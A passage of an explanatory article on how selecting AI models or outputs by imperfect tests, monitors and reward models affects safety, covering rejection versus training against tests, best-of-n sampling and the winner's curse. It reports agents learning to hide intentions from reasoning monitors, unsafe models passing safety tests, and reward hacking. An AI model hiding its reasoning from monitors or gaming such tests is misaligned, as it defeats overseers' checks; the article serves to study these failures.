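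Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the unsafe candidates that pass the first test in the running example also pass the second. A candidate that passes both then has a 64% chance of being safe. If the second test instead accepted 30% of unsafe candidates, independently of the first, the chance would be 75%. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that, in setting research priorities, a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses, but their analysis was theoretical and did not measure this.

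Iyengar reports that when eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, a judge accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time on average. If every wrong answer had been equally convincing and the judges had erred independently, at least six of the eight would have accepted about 15% of the wrong answers. They accepted a third. More judges of the same kind would mostly repeat the panel's mistakes.

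### Rejecting failures and training against them

Matt MacDermott devised the running example in 2025 to compare discarding models that fail a safety test with penalizing failure during training. He assumes the test is easy to get around.

Discarding models that fail the test gives the 50% chance of a safe model already calculated. Adding the penalty to training probably gives only the base rate of 10%, because training then makes the small change that nearly every unsafe model needs to pass, so passing is no longer evidence of safety. MacDermott treats the 50% as a mathematical consequence of the set-up and the 10% as a strong intuition, because nobody can be certain how a penalty will affect training.

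He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test people by asking them to translate "I want a million pounds". One stops passers-by and asks them, and the first to succeed very probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the test around the corner, and the first person to read it looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but the poster gives people who don't speak French a reason and an opportunity to prepare for it.

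Experiments on training against detectors give more mixed results than the example. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's work on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, found that light training pressure from such a monitor improved behavior, but under heavy pressure agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that discusses MacDermott's argument, collects several experiments in which training against detectors produced honest models, typically when the detectors were accurate or varied, or when training could not move the model far from an honest starting point. MacDermott's 10% is therefore best read as applying to cases where a test is easy to evade and training puts heavy pressure on the model to pass it.

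Rejection also has a limit, which MacDermott acknowledges. Suppose only 1% of candidates are safe, and safe candidates are twice as likely to pass the test as unsafe ones. The odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, so a candidate that passes has only a 2% chance of being safe. Rejection preserves the information in the test, but this test contains very little. Combining tests could help in principle, since passing seven independent tests of that quality would raise the chance to 56%. But if each test accepted 90% of safe candidates and 45% of unsafe ones, the developer would need about 118 candidates to find one that passed all seven. The developer would also need seven tests with unrelated blind spots.

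### The cost of keeping a test out of training

Critics of MacDermott's argument reply that it holds the base rate fixed, when the purpose of training on a safety measure is to raise it. Under either method, Bayes' rule gives the final odds as the base odds multiplied by t/f, and the choice of method can change both factors. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so that t/f falls to 1. In the running example, the developer is still more likely to end up with a safe model if the training raises the base rate from 10% to more than 50%.

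One suggestion is that safety training works best early, when a model can't yet fake its way through a test and its motives are still easy to change. By the end of training, a model might pass the test whatever its motives, but more of the models would be safe. This is plausible but speculative, and training on some measures would make fewer of them safe. For instance, rewarding models for confessing to few mistakes would favor those that never confess to any, and passing the test could then become a bad sign.

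Rejecting a model is also expensive. In the running example, if a developer can afford only two training runs, there is a 67% chance that neither model passes. The developer must then go without a model or deploy one that failed. Companies under competitive pressure may well deploy the failed model, and the 50% calculation is then of no use to them.

These replies refute a blanket rule against training on safety measures, but they do not show that a developer can train on every measure and still trust the results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some measures in training and reserving others for evaluation. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* allows training on any measure, as long as other measures uncorrelated with it remain for checking the result. It adds that it is hard to tell whether measures are correlated, because two measures can share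 blind spots from the start or deteriorate together when training targets one of them.

### Real searches learn from their failures

MacDermott's calculation also assumes that the developer picks each new idea at random. Real developers learn from earlier scores, and often want the best test result rather than just a pass. MacDermott concedes this, but argues that the process still involves a lot of blind trial and error, and that in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

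That experience is only partly reassuring, because ordinary validation measures accuracy on data like the training data, while a safety test may have gaps that developers find by accident. The more often a developer reuses a test, the less the simple calculation applies.

Developers can also train against a test by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this can happen in many ways, for example when training data resemble the staged temptations that developers use to catch misbehavior. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding safe-looking answers can make a model's written reasoning look safe too, even if the reward never depends on the reasoning. So a developer who wants to rely on the 50% figure must leave the test out of the reward and also check that they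 did not train against it indirectly.

### Ideas that succeed or fail together

The most damaging objection to the 50% figure is that the ideas on a developer's list are not independent. They come from the same research community and use similar data and methods, so many of them may work if alignment is easy, and perhaps none will if it is hard.

In the earlier invented example, the recipe is equally likely to be sound (20% of its models are safe) or unsound (none are). The base rate and the test are the same as before, but the number of rejections now matters because each one is evidence that the recipe is unsound.

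| Candidates rejected before the first pass | Chance of safety, independent candidates | Chance of safety, one shared recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |

A developer who keeps testing candidates until one passes will accept a safe model only 35% of the time, because an unsound recipe eventually gets a model through the test when one in ten of its unsafe models passes. If the developer gives up on the recipe after five candidates, an accepted model is safe 45% of the time, but about four times in ten the developer accepts no model.

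The objection is not a reason to train on the test instead, since an unsound list of ideas would hurt that method too. Testing is still useful whenever some ideas work and others don't. But correlation means that a long run of rejections is a reason to look for a different recipe, and that a late pass from the old recipe deserves less trust than an early one.

### Resampling code until the tests pass

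Researchers can observe this effect in programming by checking accepted programs against much more thorough tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare its output with the right answer.

Stroebl and colleagues used two standard collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They filtered programs with the original unit tests and used extended versions of the collections, with many additional tests, as a proxy for true correctness. For each problem, they collected at least 200 programs per model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one HumanEval problem, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but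 it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

With unlimited attempts, a model eventually writes a program that passes the tests for almost every problem. Its accuracy is then the share of passing programs that are correct, which is the a/s ceiling averaged over problems. Weaker models had lower ceilings. For many of them, the ceiling was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so no number of retries could have closed the gap. These models are now obsolete, but the reasoning applies to any pair of models and any filter that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

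Most of the effect came from programming problems with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues also excluded problems on which the original tests rejected correct programs, which favored the filter.

They then gave 1 point for a correct program, deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong program that passed, and gave 0 points when no program passed. Computing time did not affect the score, so without a penalty for mistakes, more attempts would never have lowered it. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, and with a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

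The experiment cannot measure how much harm a mistake does in practice. That harm may be very large, since deploying an unsafe policy can be much worse than deploying nothing. In the running example, a candidate that passes one test is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so accepting it makes sense only if an unsafe policy does less harm than a safe one does good. After two independent passes, accepting it makes sense even if the harm is up to nine times the benefit.

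### Why later passes are less trustworthy

The number of attempts matters because problems differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so those that still have no passing program are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Within a single problem, a late pass is as trustworthy as an early one because each attempt is independent.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of problem, using values based on Llama 3.1 8B. Easy problems make up 58% of the total, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. On an easy problem, 4% of passing programs are wrong, and on a hard one 63% are, whatever the number of attempts. Applying Bayes' rule to these values gives the mixture:

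| Attempt that produces the first pass | Chance, before that attempt, that the problem is hard | Chance that the passing program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 62% |

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct program, the developer should stop after two attempts, because a program that passes on the third is more likely to be wrong than right. With a penalty of 4, one attempt is best, and with a penalty of 10, it is best to make none.

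Repeated failure is evidence about the source of the candidates. Here it can indicate a hard problem, just as it can indicate an unsound training recipe. In the experiment, wrong passes became much more common with extra attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but increased only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

### When the candidates become more capable

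Iyengar's later analysis confirms that success levels off at a ceiling. He also measured the false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models did worse, but they used a different measure, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

Both findings can be true because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch but much rarer. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, then out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 18 wrong ones pass, so about 15% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, then 900 correct programs and 30 wrong ones pass, so only about 3% of the passing programs are wrong.

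For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar reanalyzed programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so those results are not fresh evidence. He also ran 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a separate collection of competition problems, and found the same ordering, though with only three models.

This matters for safety because a more capable policy is not necessarily safer. In the running example, suppose a more capable generation of models has the same 10% base rate, but its unsafe members pass the test 30% of the time instead of 10%. A policy that passes the same test then has a 25% chance of being safe, down from 50%. For selectors that give a numerical score, Iyengar found that resetting the pass mark for each model removed the difference between a weaker and a stronger model. A pass/fail test has no pass mark to adjust, so a developer who changes the source of the candidates has to measure the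 test's error rates again and may need a harder test.

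## Taking the top-scoring candidate: how error grows with pool size

If candidates are independent, pool size affects how much a developer can trust the top-scoring candidate, but not how much they can trust one that passes a fixed filter. A larger pool can produce a better or worse top scorer, depending on the kind of error in the scores.

### True value plus error

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and Gaussian, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given score on average. Candidates that score 3 therefore have an average true value of 1.5 and an average error of 1.5.

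The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of N draws from a standard Gaussian averages 1.54 when N is 10, 2.51 when N is 100 and 3.24 when N is 1,000. Multiplying these numbers by √2 gives the average top score, and half of that is the winner's average true value.

| Pool size N | Top score | True value of the top scorer | Overestimate | True value of the best candidate |
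|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

A candidate picked at random has an average true value of 0, so selection helps here, and a larger pool helps more. The last column shows what a perfect selector would get. The danger is that a developer who requires a true value of 3 before deployment, and takes the top score literally, would accept the typical winner from a pool of 100, although its true value averages only 1.77.

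For large N, the highest of N Gaussian draws is roughly √(2 ln N), so the overestimate grows very slowly. With a million candidates it is about 3.4, less than twice its size at 100. The approximation is poor for small pools. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, while the exact value is 1.03.

If true values have standard deviation σᵥ, errors have standard deviation σₑ, and κ is the average highest of N standard Gaussian draws, then:

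true value of the winner = κ · σᵥ² / √(σᵥ² + σₑ²)

overestimate = κ · σₑ² / √(σᵥ² + σₑ²)

When errors are twice as spread out as true values, the top score in a pool of 100 averages 5.6, of which only 1.1 is true value.

Pool size matters here only because a larger pool raises the winning score. A candidate that scores 3.5 has the same average true value whether it came from a pool of ten or ten thousand, just as earlier rejections made no difference to a candidate that passed a filter.

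The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n sampling. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in decision analysis, which ranks options by their estimated value. The online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero. Each option's estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

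### Overestimates in practice

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The model wrote four new versions at a time, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They then measured the real improvement on 600 other questions. When the model accepted a version in the first round, the apparent gain exceeded the real one by 9.1 percentage points with 16 selection questions, 3.2 points with 64, and 0.1 points with 256. A Gaussian model, adjusted for the acceptance rule, predicted gaps of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. The predictions agreed with the results only on average, and were wrong by several points for some combinations of model and task.

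These pools had only four candidates, so a noisy test can cause a large overestimate even in a tiny pool. Reducing the noise is often more effective than shrinking the pool. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the average overestimate for a pool of N candidates is at most s√(2 ln N) if the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation s. Averaging four independent measurements of each candidate halves s and therefore the limit. Cutting a pool from 1,000 candidates to 100 lowers the limit by only 18%.

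Giving every candidate the same questions also helps. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, with a budget of 64 questions. The winner's score exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by an average of 18.9 points when each configuration had its own eight questions, and by 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64. The excess fell because each configuration had a longer test and because an unusually easy set of questions raised every score without favoring any one configuration. The shared test required 512 answers instead of 64, so it saves questions but not computing time.

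In the worst case, the score is unrelated to true quality, and choosing the top-scoring candidate selects only for error. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) reports something close to this in a search for transformations that would help an image-recognition network learn. To save time, the experiment scored each candidate after one pass through the training data, and in one setting those scores had almost no correlation with results after 20 passes. Of the five methods compared, a brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the highest average selection score and the lowest average final result. An uninformative score explains why the brute-force search found nothing good, but not why it did worse than the other methods. Its candidates may have been worse to begin with, but the experiment did not include the comparison needed to determine this.

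### A large pool uses only the top of the selector

A candidate's score quantile, u, is the share of all candidates from the same source that would score lower. If a candidate is in the top 1%, for example, u is above 0.99. For a candidate drawn at random, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of a pool has a quantile below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winner's quantile:

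N · u^(N−1)

This density is concentrated near 1 when N is large. With 64 candidates, the winner has a 47% chance of scoring in the source's top 1%.

The same density shows how far selection moves the output away from the original source. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one. The old density is 1 everywhere, so the divergence is:

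∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) · ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N − 1) · (average of ln u)

For the winner, ln u averages −1/N, so the result is:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.40 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for a pool of 10, 3.62 for 100, and 5.91 for 1,000. The formula assumes that a response gets the same score every time. Under that assumption, the divergence doesn't depend on the candidates' true value, so it is the same for a perfect selector and a badly mistaken one. KL divergence therefore measures how strongly a developer is selecting, and research on how reward models fail under optimization pressure often uses it this way.

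The formula is exact only if ties never occur. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the gap between the formula and the true divergence can be arbitrarily large. If a model can produce only two responses, each half the time, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

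*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantile density to work out which of a selector's faults matter. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in the top 0.1% of its scores, where it prefers bad candidates. The chance that the winner comes from that region is 1 − 0.999^N, or 1% for a pool of 10, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Roughly, the quality of the winner from a pool of size N depends on the selector's accuracy in the top 1/N of its scores.

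Developers usually evaluate reward models by how often they score the better of two responses higher, averaged over all kinds of pairs. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores hardly changes that average, but it can determine most selections from a pool of 1,000. Testing best-of-n on smaller pools doesn't solve the problem. Gui and colleagues prove that for any selector and any pool size, another selector could perform almost identically up to that size and then lose its whole advantage over random choice in larger pools.

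### Why the tail of the errors matters

In the running example, 10% of candidates are safe. If safe candidates have a true value of 1 and unsafe ones have a true value of 0, with the same distribution of errors for both, then a candidate that scores 5 is either safe with an error of 4 or unsafe with an error of 5. The score is evidence of safety only if an error of 4 is more likely than an error of 5. As with a filter, the ratio of the first probability to the second multiplies the odds of safety.

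The table compares three error distributions. The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the Gaussian, and errors become about 2.7 times less likely with each unit of distance from its center. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, so very large errors are rare but more likely than under the other two.

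| Score | Chance of safety, Gaussian errors | Chance of safety, Laplace errors | Chance of safety, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 23% | 10.4% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 5 is 90 times less likely than an error of 4, and this ratio grows as errors get larger. With Laplace errors, the ratio stays the same, so a score of 100 is no better evidence about the candidate than a score of 2. With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extremely high score is almost no evidence about the candidate.

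Heavy tails also make extreme scores more common. The top score in a pool typically reaches 5 with about 120 candidates when errors follow a Student's t distribution, compared with about 290,000 when errors are Gaussian.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version of this result for true values that lie within a fixed range:

- With Gaussian errors, the winner's average true value keeps improving toward the best possible value.
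- With Laplace errors, it levels off at a plateau below the best possible value.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of the whole pool, so selection from a huge pool is no better than picking at random.
- If the errors are Gaussian but larger for bad candidates, it can fall below that average.

In the last case, the Gaussian result reverses even without a heavy tail. Suppose the selector's errors vary much more for bad candidates than for good ones. Some bad candidates get very low scores, which do no harm because those candidates are never chosen, but others get very high scores. In a large enough pool, the top-scoring candidate almost certainly comes from the group with the most variable errors, which here is the bad candidates.

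Even when errors are Gaussian, enlarging the pool improves the winner's true value slowly. If true values vary continuously up to some maximum, the winner's average shortfall from that maximum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln N), where N is the pool size. Halving the average shortfall for a pool of 100 would take about 100 million candidates.

Selection is still useful when errors are heavy-tailed, because moderate scores contain information. If half the candidates are good, the best pool size is 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and about 23 with five. Mixing a few heavy-tailed errors into a mostly Gaussian selector has the same final effect, but the decline starts at larger pool sizes when their share is smaller. A reward model whose scores are nearly always sensible but very occasionally absurdly high could work well for 100 candidates and badly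 for 100,000.

### When true value turns downward

Gui and colleagues plot the average true value of candidates at each score quantile to predict the effect of any pool size. The winner's average true value is an average of this curve, weighted by the density N·u^(N−1), where N is the pool size and u is the score quantile. Adding one more candidate changes the result only if it beats the current top score, so its effect depends mainly on the curve near quantile 1 − 1/N. If the curve rises all the way to the top, a larger pool never lowers the winner's average true value. If the curve rises and then falls, the winner's average true value also rises with pool size before eventually falling.

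Khalaf and colleagues call such a fall inference-time reward hacking because selection causes it without any training. They argue that as selection becomes stronger, true value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues prove a more precise result, that true value changes direction no more often than the curve does. A mixture of easy and hard problems can make the curve change direction several times, so a developer who sees improvement stop cannot always assume that it won't resume.

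Gui and colleagues tested the theory in simulated pools of up to 512 candidates, with 20,000 pools for each combination of settings. When true values were spread evenly over a fixed range and errors were Gaussian, the true value of the top-scoring candidate never declined as the pool grew. With the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, it always declined beyond some pool size, whatever the overall correlation between score and true value. For the heaviest-tailed of these, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from a pool size of 12 to 32 and made the later loss smaller, but did not prevent it.

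In a separate simulation, the errors were Gaussian but larger for bad candidates. True values ranged from −1.73 to 1.73, with an average of 0. With the worst selector, the winner's true value peaked at a pool size of 4 and then fell by 1.94, to below that of a random pick. Another selector ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but its picks still got worse once the pool grew past 32.

### How often do real reward models fail this way?

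In a controlled test, Gui and colleagues had a small language model write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 simpler word problems. Four reward models scored the answers. When they saw both the question and the answer, there was no statistically supported decline at any pool size up to 256.

Accuracy fell as the pool grew only when the reward models were given the answers without the questions. With the Tulu-3 8B reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at a pool size of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. It fell because the answers scored in the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. When the model was also given the question, its top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

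A further test makes it doubtful that the missing question caused the decline. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with the words "Question omitted" and kept the normal conversation layout, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The original answer-only test had presented the answer as a message from the user, and this odd format may have contributed to the failure.

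Gui and colleagues also examined public data in which 13 reward models had scored responses to five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. Each prompt had 32 responses, and the responses came from four language models released in 2024. The highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, and all six involved MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. For one of the six, accuracy peaked at a pool size of 2 and was 5.9 points lower at 32. In three others, selection clearly lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

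The highest-scoring wrong programs were longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and a written description of what the function does. They less often included examples or checks. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with a reward model that gives higher scores to code that looks professional.

An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed these failures, because four of the six reward models scored the wrong program above the correct one in more than half of all pairs. Across all 65 combinations, ordinary accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the tail measurement did. The data support the idea that bad tails cause bad selections, but they contain no clear case of a reward model that performs well on average and fails only at the top.

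The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B put mostly better-than-average programs at the top when Llama 3 wrote them, but mostly worse-than-average ones when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five failing reward models also did well with some sources and badly with others. The results of a tail test, like the error rates of a filter, therefore apply only to the source of candidates tested.

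Failures were rare in this data, but the largest pool had 32 candidates. By the 1/N rule, taking the top scorer from a pool of 1,000 means selecting from the top 0.1% of scores, and this data provides little evidence about failures in that range.

### A race between correct and incorrect candidates

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same problem as a race. Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that each group's scores are Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The top score in a group of m answers is then roughly:

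μ + σ√(2 ln m)

In a small pool, the means matter most. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy exactly when a correct answer beats a wrong one more than half the time. In a large pool the square root becomes large, so the group with the greater spread wins. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong ones the greater spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point from the two means and standard deviations, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones:

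n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

The paper tests the theory on existing collections of 10,000 responses per problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. In the average score statistics for six reward models on three sets of mathematics results, correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the greater variance in 16. About 71% of individual problems met both conditions.

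The turning point can be very far away, so these figures do not imply that most best-of-n systems are about to fail. On a set of grade-school word problems, the average statistics of one reward model give a turning point of about 20 candidates, while those of another give more than 10¹⁶, which no real pool will reach. The variance is also an imperfect guide to the upper tail. In 12 of the 18 cases, the scores of wrong answers were skewed toward low values, so some of the extra spread came from very low scores that could never be the highest.

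In practice, accuracy averaged over all the problems kept rising. With one reward model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 candidates to 39.5% at 8,192. But on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as showing reward hacking, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% over the same range. They chose these problems because accuracy declined on them, so the fall is expected, but it shows that a rising average can hide problems on which a larger pool makes failure almost certain.

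### A pool that is 95% safe

Taking the top-scoring candidate can select an unsafe policy even when almost every candidate is safe. Suppose that 95% of candidates are safe, with Gaussian scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% are unsafe, with Gaussian scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The unsafe candidates might be erratic policies that usually do badly on the test but occasionally do extremely well.

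Safe candidates score higher on average, and a safe candidate outscores an unsafe one 67% of the time, so this selector looks useful on an ordinary check. In a very small pool of four candidates, it reduces the chance of choosing an unsafe one from 5% to about 4%. With ten candidates, the chance is already about 6%.

This happens because unsafe candidates are more likely to exceed a high score. A score of 4 is three standard deviations above the mean for safe candidates, and 0.13% of them exceed it. It is two standard deviations above the mean for unsafe candidates, and 2.3% of them exceed it. Given the size of each group, safe candidates scoring above 4 make up 0.128% of the pool and unsafe ones make up 0.114%, so 47% of the candidates above 4 are unsafe.

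| Pool size N | Score that the top of the pool typically reaches | Unsafe share of candidates above that score | Chance that the winner is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 13% | 12% |
| 400 | 4 | 47% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 5 | 91% | 81% |

Each row uses the pool size at which an average of one candidate exceeds that row's score. The last column is slightly lower than the one before it because the top score varies between pools and is sometimes below the typical level.

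No candidate has changed between the rows. About 2,850 of the 3,000 policies in the largest pool are safe, but taking the top-scoring candidate gives an unsafe one four times out of five. Picking at random among the candidates that score above 1 would give an unsafe one about 3% of the time, regardless of pool size, as long as at least one candidate scores that high.

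## How many candidates an imperfect selector can support

The best pool size depends on how rare good candidates are and how accurate the selector is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this relationship in best-of-n sampling.

### The two parts of the loss

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with an ideal policy that the developer would like to match. The loss is the amount by which the average true value of best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy's. Suppose that true values and proxy scores both lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the loss is then at most:

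C/N + √(N · ε²)

Here C measures how rarely the source produces what the ideal policy would produce. The selector's mean squared error, ε², is the squared difference between proxy score and true value, averaged over responses drawn from the source.

The first part is the loss from not finding good candidates. Huang and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient. It is the average, over the ideal policy's responses, of the ideal policy's probability of giving a response divided by the source's probability of giving it. A higher C is worse, and C is not the probability that the pool contains a safe candidate. For example, if 10% of the source's responses are good and the ideal policy is the source with the bad ones removed, the ideal policy gives each good response ten times as often as the source does, so C is 10. If only 0.1% are good, C is 1,000.

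The second part comes from the selector's mistakes. A response can win only if it is in the pool, and the chance that it appears in N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one. Best-of-n can therefore make a response at most N times as common as it was in the source. If the selector's mistakes are concentrated on the responses that win, the mean squared error among winners can be as high as N · ε². Taking the square root converts this back into a difference in value.

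As N grows, the first part shrinks and the second grows. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−C/N² + ε/(2√N) = 0, so N = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

At that pool size the loss is about 1.9 · (C · ε²)^(1/3).

Suppose C is 10 and ε is 0.01, so the selector's scores are typically off by a hundredth of the scale. The best pool size is then about 159.

| Pool size N | Loss from missing good candidates | Loss from the selector's mistakes | Total |
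|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 10,000 candidates, the limit on the loss covers the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. A selector with a tenth of the error would support about 740 candidates and reduce the best total to 0.04. If good responses were so rare that C was 1,000, the original selector's best pool size would be about 3,400, but the limit on the loss would still be 0.88. These numbers leave out the constants, so they illustrate how the quantities are related but shouldn't be used to set N for a real system.

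### Why the growth is a worst case

Huang and colleagues prove that the second part of the formula can't be improved in general, because for every pool size there is a problem on which best-of-n loses about that much. Their simplest example has three possible responses. The first is common and worthless. The second has a true value of 1, and the source produces it with probability 1/C. The third has a true value of 1 − √(N · ε²), and the source produces it with probability 1/(2N), but the selector gives it the top score.

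The trap is so rare that it adds only ε²/2 to the selector's mean squared error. Yet a pool of N candidates contains it about 39% of the time, and best-of-n then always picks it. If ε is 0.01 and the pool has 1,000 candidates, the trap appears once in 2,000 responses and has a true value of 0.68. With a pool of 10,000, it appears once in 20,000 responses and has a true value of 0.

However, the example needs a new trap for each pool size. With a single trap whose true value is 0.68, best-of-n loses 0.32 each time it picks the trap, so the loss levels off at 0.32 however large the pool becomes. The √N growth comes from taking the worst selector at each pool size, and a particular selector may do much better. A developer can't tell from the formula which kind of selector they have. Huang and colleagues add that it may be impossible to know the pool size at which the decline begins, especially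 for an individual prompt.

On some problems, provably no selection rule can bring the loss below about √(C · ε²)/4. Best-of-N can't always get close to this limit, because raising N finds better candidates but also gives the selector's mistakes more influence, and the developer can't adjust one effect without changing the other.

Best-of-n needs a much smaller pool if the ideal policy makes no response more than C∞ times as likely as the source does, for some fixed number C∞. The first part of the loss then falls exponentially, as e^(−N/C∞). In the example where the ideal policy simply removes the bad responses, C∞ is 10, so the general formula was too cautious. About 46 candidates are enough, and the total loss is about 0.08 instead of 0.19. Graded qualities can be harder for best-of-n than pass/fail qualities such as correctness.

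### Tests on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Four small language models each generated about 20,000 answers per problem, and four reward models scored them. The researchers then drew many pools of different sizes from these answers.

The table shows the results for pools of 8,192. Each figure is the change in accuracy relative to a single random answer, so +10% means a rise from 50% to 55%.

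| Language model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the pool grew. By 8,192 candidates, its selections were less accurate than random picks for all four language models. The other three reward models still gave gains at that size, although the +1.2% gain is about as large as its standard error. Accuracy with these three may also have peaked at a smaller pool size.

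On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so selecting the top-scoring answer from a large enough pool would always give a correct one. A real selector can therefore behave in the opposite way to the worst case in the trap example, though ArmoRM may behave differently on other problems.

Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so the theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen pool size should do nearly as well as possible. As predicted, best-of-n performed about as well as the more pessimistic selection rule that Huang and colleagues designed to avoid the decline.

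### Average value or win rate?

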